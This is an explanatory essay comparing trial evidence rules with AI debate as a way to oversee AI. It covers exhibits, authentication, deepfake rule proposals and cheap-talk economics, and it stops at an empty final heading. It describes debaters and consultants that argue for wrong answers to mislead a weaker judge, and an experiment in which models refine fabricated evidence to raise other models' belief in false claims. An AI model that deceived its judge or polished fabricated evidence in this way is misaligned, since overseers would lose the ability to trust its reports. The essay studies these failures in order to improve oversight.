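# Exhibits, compelled disclosure and checkable facts in trials and in AI debate

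## How an AI debate works and what an outside check is

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people responsible for them. Two AI models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a less capable or less informed judge, who may be a person or another model, picks the winner. The method belongs to a field called scalable oversight, which looks for ways to check AI work that remain effective when the work is beyond the checker's own abilities. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls debate the leading protocol in that field but proposes a replacement.

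The original proposal for AI debate compared it to a trial. In court, too, two advocates argue before a fact-finder, the judge or jury that decides the facts, who knows less about the case than they do. But the fact-finder can directly examine the documents, objects and records that the advocates argue over. In an AI debate, the judge may have only what the two models write. This depends on the debate's design, and designs differ a good deal.

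### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses a problem in training AI models. Developers shape a model's behaviour partly by having people rate its outputs and training it towards whatever they rate highly. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. With a very long proof or an intricate plan, they may not be able to, and training then rewards whatever looks good. The paper proposes training a second model to point out flaws in the first one's answer, letting the first model reply, and continuing until the remaining disagreement is small enough for a person to settle.

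In an AI debate, two models receive a question and each states an answer. They take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge then reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum (one model's gain is the other's loss), so neither benefits from going easy on the other. During training, the verdict is the reward. Afterwards, developers can ask for an answer without a debate, hoping that the model has learned to give answers that would survive one. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes the same approach, in which models could learn honesty through reinforcement learning (training that makes rewarded behaviour more frequent) if the set-up favours honesty.

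Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. One model, Alice, proposes Alaska. The other, Bob, proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees a single line of argument chosen by two strong opponents, rather than a full comparison of Alaska and Bali. Irving and colleagues treat the outcome as evidence about all the arguments the models did not make, much as one game of Go between strong players is evidence about which opening was better.

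Everything then rests on what they call the central claim, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A liar has to defend every part of a false story against an opponent of equal ability, and the opponent needs to find only one flaw. If the claim holds, honesty is the winning strategy and training should find it. Irving and colleagues say that only experiment can show whether it holds in a given setting, and the results so far are uneven. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate helped human judges, but among AI judges it raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from about 85% to 90% in one condition and lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 from about 85% to 79%. (The drop narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.)

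In the original game, unlike in a trial, each model chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Most experimenters instead assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, to measure how often the judge picks the right answer.

### Consultancy, the usual comparison

To learn whether the second model helps, an experimenter needs a version without it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced one called consultancy. A single expert argues for one answer, and the judge may question the expert for as long as seems useful before deciding. The experimenters give the expert the correct answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise, without telling the judge which. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings, in which a lone model may have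 learned only to sound truthful.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) surveys earlier experiments and reports that judges generally do worse under consultancy than under debate when the consultant has the wrong answer half the time. It also points out that a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is already in something like a consultancy.

The comparison may make debate look better than it is, though. An assistant in everyday use presumably doesn't try to deceive its user on half of all questions, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports published criticism of consultancy as a benchmark. Researchers have therefore added other benchmarks. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) includes open consultancy, in which the lone model chooses which answer to argue for, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also compares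 debate with a judge who sees the proposed answer without any argument.

### One late delivery, in court and in debate

Suppose a factory orders machine parts on 31 December 2025, and the contract gives the seller 60 days to deliver. The seller says the parts arrived on 27 February. The buyer says they arrived on 4 March and refuses to pay the full price.

In court, the seller's lawyer produces a delivery receipt dated 27 February and signed by the buyer's warehouse clerk. The receipt is an exhibit, which is a document, object or recording that a party puts before the fact-finder as evidence. The buyer's lawyer can argue that the clerk wrote the wrong date, that the receipt belongs to another shipment, or that someone forged the signature. But neither lawyer can change the receipt itself by arguing, and the fact-finder can read it, compare the signature with others and listen to the clerk.

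In an AI debate, two models argue the same dispute before a judge who has only their statements to go on. One model states that the driver unloaded the parts on the morning of 27 February and that the clerk signed for them. The other states that no truck came before 4 March. Both accounts are fluent and confident. If the judge asks for more detail, each model supplies it, and the judge still can't tell which account is true. Economists call such statements cheap talk, because a speaker gives up nothing by making them and nobody can verify them. Even a model's recitation of the receipt's wording is cheap talk if the judge can't see the receipt.

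The vacation example has the same gap. The judge trusts Bob's claim that an expedited passport takes two weeks, or relies on Alice to object if it is false. If Alice had replied that it takes ten weeks, the judge would have had no way to tell which number was right.

Irving and colleagues saw this. Where the material behind a question is too large to show the judge, they let the debaters reveal small pieces of it, and they attach a condition: a revealed piece must not be able to lie. Their example is a coin flip. If nobody ever uncovers the coin, a debate over heads or tails is useless. (Their own first experiment met the condition by letting debaters reveal real pixels of a hidden image.)

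An outside check is any way for the judge to confirm a fact without trusting either debater. The signed receipt is one, and calling the clerk or looking up the passport office's published waiting times would be others. A good argument connects facts to a conclusion, but it is not an outside check, because its reasoning can be flawless even if the facts are invented.

American courts explain this difference to jurors explicitly. The Ninth Circuit's *1.10 What is Not Evidence*, a model instruction for federal trials in the western United States, limits jurors to the testimony and exhibits received into evidence and adds that "Arguments and statements by lawyers are not evidence." If jurors remember the facts differently from how a lawyer states them, the jurors' memory controls. A judge who applied that instruction to the bare debate about the machine parts would have no evidence to consider.

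The arguments still have some value. If the second model states that the clerk was on leave all week and later that the clerk signed on 4 March, during that week, its opponent can point out the contradiction and the judge can see it. But a capable liar will keep the story consistent, leaving the judge with two consistent stories. Argument is also still needed when there is a receipt, since someone has to persuade the court that unloading crates at the gate counts as "delivery" under the contract.

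### What the judge can settle by thinking

The judge can check whether 27 February was within the 60 days without a receipt. January has 31 days and February 2026 has 28, so the sixtieth day after 31 December is 1 March, and 27 February is the fifty-eighth. The judge can do this sum on paper, so it doesn't matter which model raised it or how honest that model is. The date on which a truck reached a warehouse is a claim about the world, so the judge needs evidence for it and can't work it out by reasoning alone.

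Debate looks strongest on arithmetical claims. Irving and colleagues show why with an example about prime numbers, and here is a smaller version. There are six primes below 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice says there are seven. Alice must then divide the total between the numbers 0 to 7 and the numbers 8 to 15. The true counts are four and two, so Alice has to inflate one of them and claims four and three. Bob disputes the upper half. Alice splits it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob disputes the second group. Alice then claims one prime in the pair 12 and 13 and one in the pair 14 and 15. Bob disputes the last pair, so Alice has to name a prime in it, say 15. Alice loses when the judge divides 15 by 3 and finds that it isn't prime.

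Narrowing sixteen numbers down to one took four halvings, and a trillion would take about forty. The judge would still only have to check some additions and test one number at the end. Bob has to be able to spot which half is wrong, but he doesn't need to be eloquent.

The general version comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. Let *q* be the question and *H* a judge limited to polynomial time, meaning that its computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If a single model may offer a supporting statement *x*, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an *x* that makes *H*(*q*, *x*) accept", the class known as NP. With an opponent, the form becomes "there is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) accepts whatever reply *y* the opponent gives". Each further exchange extends the form in the same way.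 With polynomially many exchanges and perfect play, debate covers the class PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it runs for an exponentially long time. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy, since real models do not play perfectly. The assumption that matters more for the machine parts is that *H* reaches its verdict from the question and the debaters' statements alone, because the question does not include the truck's arrival date.

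Halving the dispute does not by itself settle the question about the truck either. The two models can narrow their dispute from "the parts were on time" to "the parts came on 27 February" to "a truck passed the gate at 9:40 that morning". Each claim is smaller than the one before, but the judge cannot work out any of them by reasoning alone, so the narrowing helps only if there was a camera at the gate.

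How much a judge can settle by thinking depends on the judge. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics unfamiliar to the judge. The debaters narrow it to one inference, that a certain construction is unique because it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and both forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique. Someone who knows none of these terms can still see that the conclusion follows if both sides accept the premises. Irving and colleagues expected the example to make readers uneasy, and left open whether real people could judge such debates reliably.

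Early experimenters mostly worked around that difficulty. Their models were weaker than people and could not out-reason a human judge, so researchers followed a suggestion by Irving and colleagues and gave the debaters more information than the judge instead of greater ability. In a hidden-text task, the debaters can read a source text and the judge cannot. In a closed question, there is no source text, and the debaters and the judge see the same material and differ only in ability. Jiang and colleagues object that missing information is a poor substitute for missing ability, and that most of the good results for debate come from hidden-text experiments. An outside check is also easiest to supply in those experiments, because there is a text to check against.

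### Four questions to ask of any check

Checks differ in how much they protect the judge. Four questions bring out the differences:

- Who chooses the item?
- Who confirms that it is genuine?
- Can a side be made to produce what hurts it?
- What follows when a check fails?

A useful comparison for the receipt is the quotation check in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The debaters argued about a story that the judge could not read. When a debater quoted the story, software marked the quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly and as unverified if it did not. The experimenters told the judge to trust only verified quotations.

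In both cases an interested party chooses what to show the judge. The seller offers the receipt because it helps their case, and a debater quotes the lines that support its answer. Even a genuine item can mislead if it is the only one the judge sees.

Courts and AI debates confirm evidence differently. A court needs some reason to believe that the receipt is what the seller says it is, such as the clerk's testimony, and the rules of evidence determine what is sufficient. The post *parallels between ai safety by debate and evidence law* suggests borrowing from those rules for AI debate, for instance by having a mediator screen out some arguments before the judge sees them. Khan and colleagues' software is neutral between the debaters and more exact than any comparison of signatures. But it confirms only that the words occur in the story, not that they mean what the debater takes them to mean.

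Suppose next that the buyer keeps a gate log, and the log shows a truck on 27 February. Courts have compelled disclosure for this, a legal duty to hand over relevant material, including material that hurts one's own case. In US civil procedure it is called discovery. Khan and colleagues' debaters had no such duty, but they needed it less because the opponent could read the same story and quote the damaging passage. A consultant has no opponent to do this, so the judge may never see the passage. Michael and colleagues examined the sessions in which human consultants led the judge to a wrong answer, and in 52% of them the judge had failed to extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

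A seller caught with a forged receipt can expect to lose the case and may be prosecuted, whereas a debater caught with a false quotation in Khan and colleagues' experiment got a label on the quotation and could still win. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to punish a debater whose opponent had exposed it as misleading. Michael and colleagues deliberately relaxed this because an honest debater can misread a story, but their judges still usually turned against anyone caught in an obvious lie.

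Some AI debates have outside checks, in theoretical work as well as in experiments with stories. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the judge an oracle, a source of answers that the judge may query and trust. The oracle represents human judgement together with outside feedback, such as search results or readings from a camera or sensor. In the simplest protocol, which *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains in plain terms, one model writes down every step of its work, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step, with at most one query to the oracle. The theory assumes that the oracle is reliable. In practice, someone would have to make sure of that, for example by checking that the clock on a warehouse's gate camera is right.

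Michael and colleagues expected later debates to use other kinds of evidence, including interpreters that run a disputed program, links to web pages, and experiments that the debaters propose and the judge carries out. The statement that AI debate lacks exhibits is therefore too broad to be judged true or false, because it doesn't specify which check is missing from which design. It fits the two models that argue about the machine parts using only text, but not Khan and colleagues' debates, which have quotations but no duty to disclose.

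## How courts authenticate and exclude evidence

Suppose the dispute about the machine parts goes to a federal court in the United States, where a jury will decide the facts. The seller's lawyer first offers the delivery receipt to the judge, the buyer's lawyer may object, and the judge decides under the Federal Rules of Evidence whether the jury may see it. If the judge admits it, the jurors decide whether to believe it. In most AI debates, nobody filters what the two models write, so the judge does both jobs at once.

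### From the seller's file to the jury

The receipt has to be relevant. Rule 401 requires only "any tendency to make a fact more or less probable", provided the fact matters to the case, and Rule 402 excludes evidence that fails this test. A signature dated 27 February passes easily, but the colour of the truck doesn't pass unless somebody disputes which truck came. The two rules guard against verdicts based on facts irrelevant to the dispute, and they exclude very little.

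Someone also has to talk about the receipt, and Rule 602 lets an ordinary witness testify only about matters of which they have personal knowledge. The driver who unloaded the crates qualifies. A sales manager who sat in another city and assumed that the truck had left on schedule does not. The error here is guesswork presented as observation. (Neither model in the bare debate about the parts ever saw a truck, so under this rule neither could tell the jury when one arrived.)

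The next step is authentication, governed by Rule 901(a). It is usually enough for the driver to testify that this is the form the clerk signed, or for a colleague who knows the clerk's handwriting to identify the signature. The rule guards against both forgeries and honest mix-ups, such as a receipt from a different shipment.

The seller needs only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that the item is genuine, even if the judge isn't convinced. Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to these rules, explains this standard in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). If the buyer insists that someone forged the signature, the jury will normally hear both sides and decide. The standard is stricter for most other preliminary questions, where the party offering the evidence must show that the necessary facts are more likely than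 not true.

Rule 902 lets parties authenticate some items without a witness, including newspapers, sealed public records and, with a written certificate, business records and the output of electronic systems. The buyer's gate log could be authenticated with such a certificate. But the certificate shows only that the printout came from the gate system, and the other side may still object that the information in it is unreliable, for example because the gate's clock was slow.

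These requirements can also exclude documents that may be genuine. Furman describes recent federal prosecutions for crimes in Indian country in which prosecutors failed to prove someone's Indian status because they could not meet the conditions for admitting a record by certificate. In May 2026 the committee voted 8 to 1 to seek public comment on a proposal to make sealed and signed tribal records self-authenticating, as those of many other governments already are.

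Rule 1002 requires the original writing, recording or photograph when a party wants to prove what it contains. The seller can't have a manager recite the receipt from memory instead of producing it. Rule 1003 usually allows a photocopy, unless someone raises a genuine question about the original. These rules guard against changes in wording between the document and the courtroom, and Khan and colleagues' quotation software catches the same kind of change.

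The hearsay rule may still exclude the receipt. Rule 801 defines hearsay as a statement that someone made outside the current trial and that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. "Received 27 February" fits that definition. Rule 802 excludes hearsay unless an exception applies, because jurors might otherwise rely on a person whose memory and honesty nobody can test by questioning. A letter from a neighbour who saw the truck would probably be excluded for this reason. The receipt is admitted because the clerk worked for the buyer, who has little ground to object that it had no chance to question its own employee. Rule 801 does not count a party's own statement as hearsay when the other side offers it, and this extends to what employees say about matters within their job while they hold it.

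If the buyer hires a handwriting examiner to testify that the signature is forged, Rule 702 applies. The judge must find it more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, that it rests on sufficient facts or data, that the examiner's methods are reliable, and that the examiner applied them reliably to this signature. This standard is much higher than the one for authenticating the receipt. Jurors can't easily assess such methods, and they may defer to a bad one because the expert has credentials.

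Even if relevant evidence satisfies every rule so far, Rule 403 lets a judge exclude it if a danger such as unfair prejudice or misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. Furman's report cites United States v. Peterson (2019), in which the defence wanted to show the jury how easy it is to fake a text message. The trial judge refused, and an appeals court agreed because nobody had connected the demonstration to the facts of the case.

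Other legal systems screen evidence far less. In a German civil case, professional judges decide the facts. Section 286 of the Code of Civil Procedure requires them to decide by their own conviction, after considering the whole hearing and all the evidence, and to give their reasons in the judgment. German civil procedure has no general ban on hearsay, so the judge could read the neighbour's letter and give it little weight because nobody had questioned the neighbour. The losing party can attack the judge's written reasons on appeal, so the protection against weak evidence comes later than in an American jury trial. This arrangement relies on trained judges to discount weak evidence after seeing it. Whether a language model acting as judge can do that is an empirical question.

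### What a genuine exhibit leaves open

The receipt shows the jury only that the clerk signed for something on 27 February. Witnesses and argument have to address whether the crates held the right parts and whether the clerk had authority to accept them. The rules described so far also do not require the seller to produce a document that hurts its own case. Discovery can require that, and the rule of completeness applies when a party reads out only part of a document.

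Some exhibits mean little to jurors until an expert interprets them. For decades, FBI examiners compared hairs from crime scenes with suspects' hairs under a microscope and told juries what the resemblance meant. In April 2015 the FBI and the US Department of Justice published early results of a review of cases from before 2000. Examiners had testified against the defendant in 268 of the trials reviewed by then, and the reviewers found erroneous statements in 257 (96%) of those trials. At least 35 of the defendants had been sentenced to death, and the reviewers found errors in 33 of their cases.

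These errors could occur even when the hairs were genuine. A microscope can show that two hairs look alike, but examiners told jurors that a hair came from the defendant, or gave odds that no data supported. The review counted errors in testimony, not wrongful convictions, since other evidence may have supported a verdict. It also covered cases from before 2000, when Rule 702 gained its present tests of method. Still, the same kind of mistake repeatedly got through trials that had physical exhibits, sworn witnesses and opposing lawyers.

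### AI-made fakes and the draft Rule 901(c)

Authentication by a witness assumes that the witness can tell real evidence from fake evidence. A deepfake (a realistic but false recording or image made with AI) weakens that assumption, because a person who was at the scene may watch a fake of it and sincerely confirm that it is accurate.

Furman's committee opened its meeting of 15 October 2026 with a panel on the problem. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Shira Anderson, a policy counsel at OpenAI, doubted that a scientific method for detecting AI images would exist in the future. Devin Norder, a product director at Meta, told the committee that people cannot distinguish the output of recent models from authentic media. Both have worked on systems for labelling AI-made media, so they know the subject well but also have a professional interest in labelling as the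 alternative to detection.

Few federal judges have encountered alleged deepfakes so far. The Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, surveyed federal judges in January 2026 and received 931 responses, a 45% response rate. Fifteen judges reported that a party had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. Only five of the fifteen thought rule changes deserved consideration, according to Starling Lab (2026), a research group based at Stanford.

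The survey can include only the fakes that somebody questioned. Brinsa describes a federal case in Texas in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material, and a person was indicted for something that never happened. The government later had the case dismissed without explanation on the docket, and the fabrication was revealed in open court when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that the informant used AI. The committee learned of the case because one judge mentioned it in a survey response.

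In May 2026 the committee decided that a deepfake rule was not yet warranted, but it keeps a working draft, Rule 901(c), in reserve. Under the draft, a party who calls an item an AI fabrication would first have to present evidence sufficient to support that finding. The side offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. Today, if the seller offered footage of the truck from a camera at the gate, the judge would probably let the jury see it on the driver's word that it is accurate. Under the draft, the driver's word would ordinarily not be enough if the buyer produced sufficient evidence of tampering.

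Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the committee, has proposed a list of eight signs that might serve as such evidence. They include inconsistent timestamps, missing metadata, known use of AI tools by the party offering the item, and gaps in the chain of custody, which is the record of who has held the item. By Brinsa's count, at most two of the eight describe anything a person could see or hear in the item itself. The rest concern the file's history and whether it fits with other evidence.

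Asking the challenger for evidence first also makes it harder for a party to disown a genuine recording by pointing out that fakes exist. Some writers call the benefit liars get from this tactic the "liar's dividend". Audrey Mitchell describes an example, Huang v. Tesla, on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog. The plaintiff asked Tesla to admit that a video of Elon Musk discussing the safety of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was authentic. Tesla refused, arguing that Musk's fame made him a possible target for deepfakes. The court rebuked the company and worried that every famous person could use the same excuse.

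*Deepfakes in Court*, an article in the *University of Chicago Legal Forum*, proposes relying on the existing Rule 403 instead of a new rule. Judges would hold a hearing well before trial and use Rule 403 to decide whether a jury should see a disputed item at all. This would spare jurors a vivid recording that they might be unable to forget even after learning that it was probably fake. The judge would still have to estimate how much the recording proves, which depends on whether it is genuine.

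### Rule 707 and evidence that openly comes from AI

A separate proposal, Rule 707, covers evidence that everyone agrees came from an AI system. An expert witness who relies on an AI tool already has to satisfy Rule 702, but someone who runs a facial-recognition program and reports the match without knowing how the program works may not have to. Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's tests to the output itself whenever a party offers it without an expert.

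The public comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its May 2026 agenda book. Some commenters saw no problem to solve yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters found the draft's term "machine-generated" too broad.

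On 7 May 2026 the committee chose not to advance the rule and revised it for further study. The new version refers to artificial intelligence and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional circumstances, other proof could suffice, such as validation studies with a low error rate. Under the draft's explanatory note, courts would consider whether the training data suit the population in the case and whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable.

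The committee's parent body took no action on the rule in June either, according to the law firm Proskauer. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that any version is more than three years from taking effect. By early November 2026, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI project. At the end of 2026, neither Rule 707 nor Rule 901(c) is law, and courts handle AI evidence under the older rules.

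Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, would close the gap differently. In the abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant did it. If a person had told the officer the same thing, it would be hearsay. Bellin proposes widening the definition of hearsay to cover statements by AI and letting the existing exceptions admit the useful ones. Furman's committee had thought hearsay a poor fit, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. That seems a weak objection to Bellin's proposal, because he wants to use the hearsay rule to exclude AI statements by default. Under either proposal, an AI system's statement would need some outside support before a jury could rely on it.

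### Evidence law as a model for AI debate

Cullen O'Keefe, who wrote the post on parallels between AI debate and evidence law, thinks debate designers can learn from the rules of evidence. Court cases are among the few debates with high stakes, a human who decides the facts, and strict limits on what advocates may do. Parliamentary and election debates also have high stakes, but O'Keefe considers them less restricted and less aimed at the truth. The rules of evidence come from long experience with court cases, so the kinds of argument they exclude might also mislead the judge of an AI debate.

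O'Keefe suggests that developers could use a mediator to screen the debate, and could also train debaters not to make certain kinds of argument. One example is the court rule against using a person's character to prove that they acted in keeping with it. A debater would break the equivalent rule by arguing that its opponent lied in an earlier debate and is therefore lying now.

The mediator would restore the division of labour between judge and jury in an American court. It seems most practical for enforcing rules about the form of an argument, since software or a modest model could spot a remark about the opponent's record. Rule 403 would be much harder to copy, because the mediator would have to know how much an argument proves before excluding it as more misleading than informative. A mediator that could work that out reliably could judge the debate itself. Training the debaters to avoid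 bad arguments removes the need for a mediator at run time, but someone still has to recognise those arguments during training.

The rules of evidence are useful to a jury because authenticated exhibits and sworn testimony remain after the judge excludes bad material. Even perfect screening would not supply missing evidence, such as a receipt.

A commenter on the post questioned whether the rules had developed towards truth. The commenter suggested that they may instead have come to serve the legal system's purposes better, and that the relation between those purposes and truth is probably complicated. The people who changed the rules could also have been wrong about which evidence leads to bad decisions. O'Keefe replied that truth is the rules' stated aim and explains most of their content, from the generous test of relevance to the exceptions that allow for human errors in weighing evidence.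 O'Keefe argued that the legal system pursues its other aims mostly outside evidence law, through rules such as time limits on lawsuits, which bring finality, and the standard of proof in criminal trials, which reflects a preference for punishing too little over punishing too much. O'Keefe conceded that evidence law has some exceptions, such as the privilege that protects conversations between lawyers and clients, but added that courts interpret these privileges narrowly because they work against the truth.

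The reply deals well with the purpose of the rules, but it doesn't address the worry that rule-makers misjudged what misleads people. Even if they judged people correctly, a language model may make different mistakes from a juror. Another commenter, who liked the proposal, warned that evidence law is specialised for questions such as guilt and may not carry over entirely.

### Fabricated evidence before a model

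An experiment from January 2026 gives some idea of how a model treats unauthenticated evidence. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to write false claims at three levels of difficulty, based on real news articles from eight fields, including health and sport. An easy claim flatly contradicts the facts, a medium one mixes accurate context with invented details, and a hard one stays close to the article but changes its logic or omits something important. They produced 200 claims per level in each field, or 4,800 in all.

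They then had models fabricate support for each claim, such as expert statements or supposed leaks. A Planner model drafted the items, a Reviewer flagged anything that conflicted with well-known facts, and a Refiner rewrote the items to remove the conflicts while keeping the misleading story. The cycle repeated until the Reviewer accepted the evidence or the process reached its round limit. Human experts also judged 89.5% of the results credible.

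Wan and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5, GPT-3.5-turbo and several from the Llama and Qwen families. Each model rated its belief in a claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe), with and without the fabricated evidence. On average, the evidence raised belief in the false claims by 93.0%. In 29% of cases, it also changed cautious advice, such as waiting for confirmation, to riskier advice, such as acting at once.

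Percentages are awkward on a scale that starts at 1, so GPT-5's actual scores are easier to interpret:

| Evidence shown to GPT-5 | Easy claims | Hard claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.19 | 1.94 |
| Fabricated by an earlier method | 1.26 | 1.72 |
| After one round of refinement | 2.39 | 3.57 |
| After three rounds of refinement | 2.86 | 3.91 |

On hard claims, GPT-5 moved about half the scale, from disbelief to belief. On easy ones, it still leaned slightly towards disbelief at the end. Evidence from the earlier method hardly moved it, and made it a little more sceptical of hard claims. Most of the damage came from evidence that another model had polished until a reviewer stopped objecting. Developers who reward a debater for winning over a judge give it a similar incentive to polish its evidence.

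The experiment had no opponent to object to the evidence, and the model couldn't look anything up. Wan and colleagues did not compare fabricated evidence with authenticated evidence, so their results don't show how much authentication would have helped. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to fool. Some of the models' shift toward the claims was also reasonable, because a person who reads several plausible reports in favour of a claim, and can't check any of them, ought to find the claim somewhat more likely.

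As a defence, Wan and colleagues added an analyst model that infers the intent behind the evidence and warns the first model before it gives its rating. The warnings consistently reduced the shift in belief. Unlike authentication, this defence infers why someone might have written an item without tracing where it came from. A seller who produces a genuine delivery receipt also has an obvious motive, so an analyst that relied on motive alone might treat the receipt much as it would treat a forged one.

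## Why checkable evidence changes a contest between advocates

The analyst model in Wan and colleagues' experiment had to guess why someone had written an item. The judge of a trial or an AI debate already knows that each side is speaking to win. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied what a judge can still learn from such speakers. They have found that it depends mostly on whether a speaker could have sent the same message if it were false.

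### When talk carries no information

Suppose the judge in the machine-parts case starts out thinking it equally likely that the parts came on time or late. The seller profits from a finding of "on time" in either case, so if the judge gave the seller's word any weight, the seller would say "on time" in either case. For the same reason, the buyer always says "late". The judge hears the same two statements whatever happened. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives

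P(on time | both statements) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/2.

Each 1 is the probability of hearing these statements, which is the same whether the parts were on time or late. The judge's estimate therefore doesn't change, and a judge who started at 70% would stay at 70%.

In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's standard model of cheap talk, published in 1982, talk can be informative when the two parties share some interests. Communication can become uninformative as their aims diverge, according to the summary of the results in *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026). An advocate who wants the same verdict whatever the facts is an extreme example of this divergence.

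Adding a second speaker doesn't help by itself. *Nothing But the Truth?* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) extends the theory to two experts, one who gains if the listener decides correctly and one who gains if the listener decides wrongly. The listener knows this but doesn't know which expert is which. If one says "a" and the other says "b", the listener has no reason to trust either. The judge in most AI debate experiments is in the same position. The debater with the right answer gains if the judge decides correctly, the other gains if the judge decides wrongly, and the judge can tell them apart only by evaluating what they say.

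### Evidence that a liar can't produce

Hard evidence changes the calculation because a speaker can present it only if it is true. Suppose the parties now agree that the parts arrived but dispute what they were worth. The judge thinks the value is equally likely to have been $1,000, $2,000, $3,000 or $4,000, and will award the expected value. The seller has an inspection report that gives the true value and can't be forged, but doesn't have to disclose it.

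If no seller ever showed the report, the judge would award the average, $2,500. A seller with a $3,000 or $4,000 report therefore does better by showing it. Once those sellers do, only sellers with a $1,000 or $2,000 report stay silent, so the judge cuts the award for silence to $1,500. Now the seller with the $2,000 report also does better by showing it. Only the $1,000 seller is left, so the judge can infer that value from silence. The judge learns the value every time, even though no rule requires disclosure.

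Economists call this unraveling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument in 1981, and *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) examines when it fails. In the paper's model, a message is a set of possibilities that must include the true one, so the sender can withhold information but can't lie. A seller whose parts were worth $3,000 may state that they were worth at least $2,000, but not at least $4,000.

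Unraveling requires the seller to gain from every increase in the judge's estimate. Titova and Zhang point out that this can fail when the decision maker has only two choices, as the judge of an AI debate usually does. Suppose the court must either enforce the contract in full or cancel it, and would enforce it whenever the parts' expected value is above $2,000. If every seller stays silent, the expected value is $2,500 and the court enforces the contract. Even a seller with a $4,000 report gains nothing by showing it, so no seller has a reason to show a report. The court then enforces contracts for parts worth $1,000 that it would have cancelled if it had seen the report.

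The court's mistakes all favor the seller, though. Titova and Zhang prove that in any equilibrium (a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own) the sender, here the seller, does at least as well as by revealing everything. A seller with a good case can prove it, so the court never cancels a contract that it ought to enforce. The remaining risk is that a weak case may look strong enough for the court to enforce a contract it ought to cancel.

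### When the judge can't tell whether evidence exists

Unraveling also requires the judge to know that a report exists. Suppose the inspector fails to turn up half the time, and a seller without a report can't prove that there isn't one. As before, the judge awards the expected value.

Sellers with reports of $3,000 or $4,000 still show them. The silent sellers are now a mixture. Two thirds of them have no report, and their parts were worth $2,500 on average. The other third are hiding a report of $1,000 or $2,000, which averages $1,500. The judge's best award for silence is therefore

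2/3 × $2,500 + 1/3 × $1,500 ≈ $2,167.

This is more than $2,000, so the seller with the $2,000 report withholds it and unraveling stops halfway. Honest sellers whose inspector never came lose about $333 on average because the judge can't tell them apart from sellers who are hiding something. Mahmud and colleagues trace this result to a 1985 paper by Dye. If evidence is sometimes unavailable, silence becomes ambiguous and some information can stay hidden.

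The problem is easier to solve if the opponent also has a copy of the report. The buyer shows it if the value is low, and the seller shows it if the value is high. The judge doesn't have to work out what silence means, because one side always wants to show the report. The same holds for the court that can only enforce or cancel. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied such competing parties in 1986. Boudreau and McCubbins describe their result as showing that even an unsophisticated decision maker will reach a fully informed decision if the litigants' interests are sufficiently opposed.

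In this example, competition works because both sides have the report. If only the seller has it, the buyer can complain that something is missing but can't show what. Legal duties to disclose are meant to solve this problem. If neither side has any evidence, the judge has only two incompatible stories, and the case for competition no longer holds. The two theories of competing advocates therefore don't contradict each other, because they rest on different assumptions about whether the advocates have evidence to show.

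### What one check is worth

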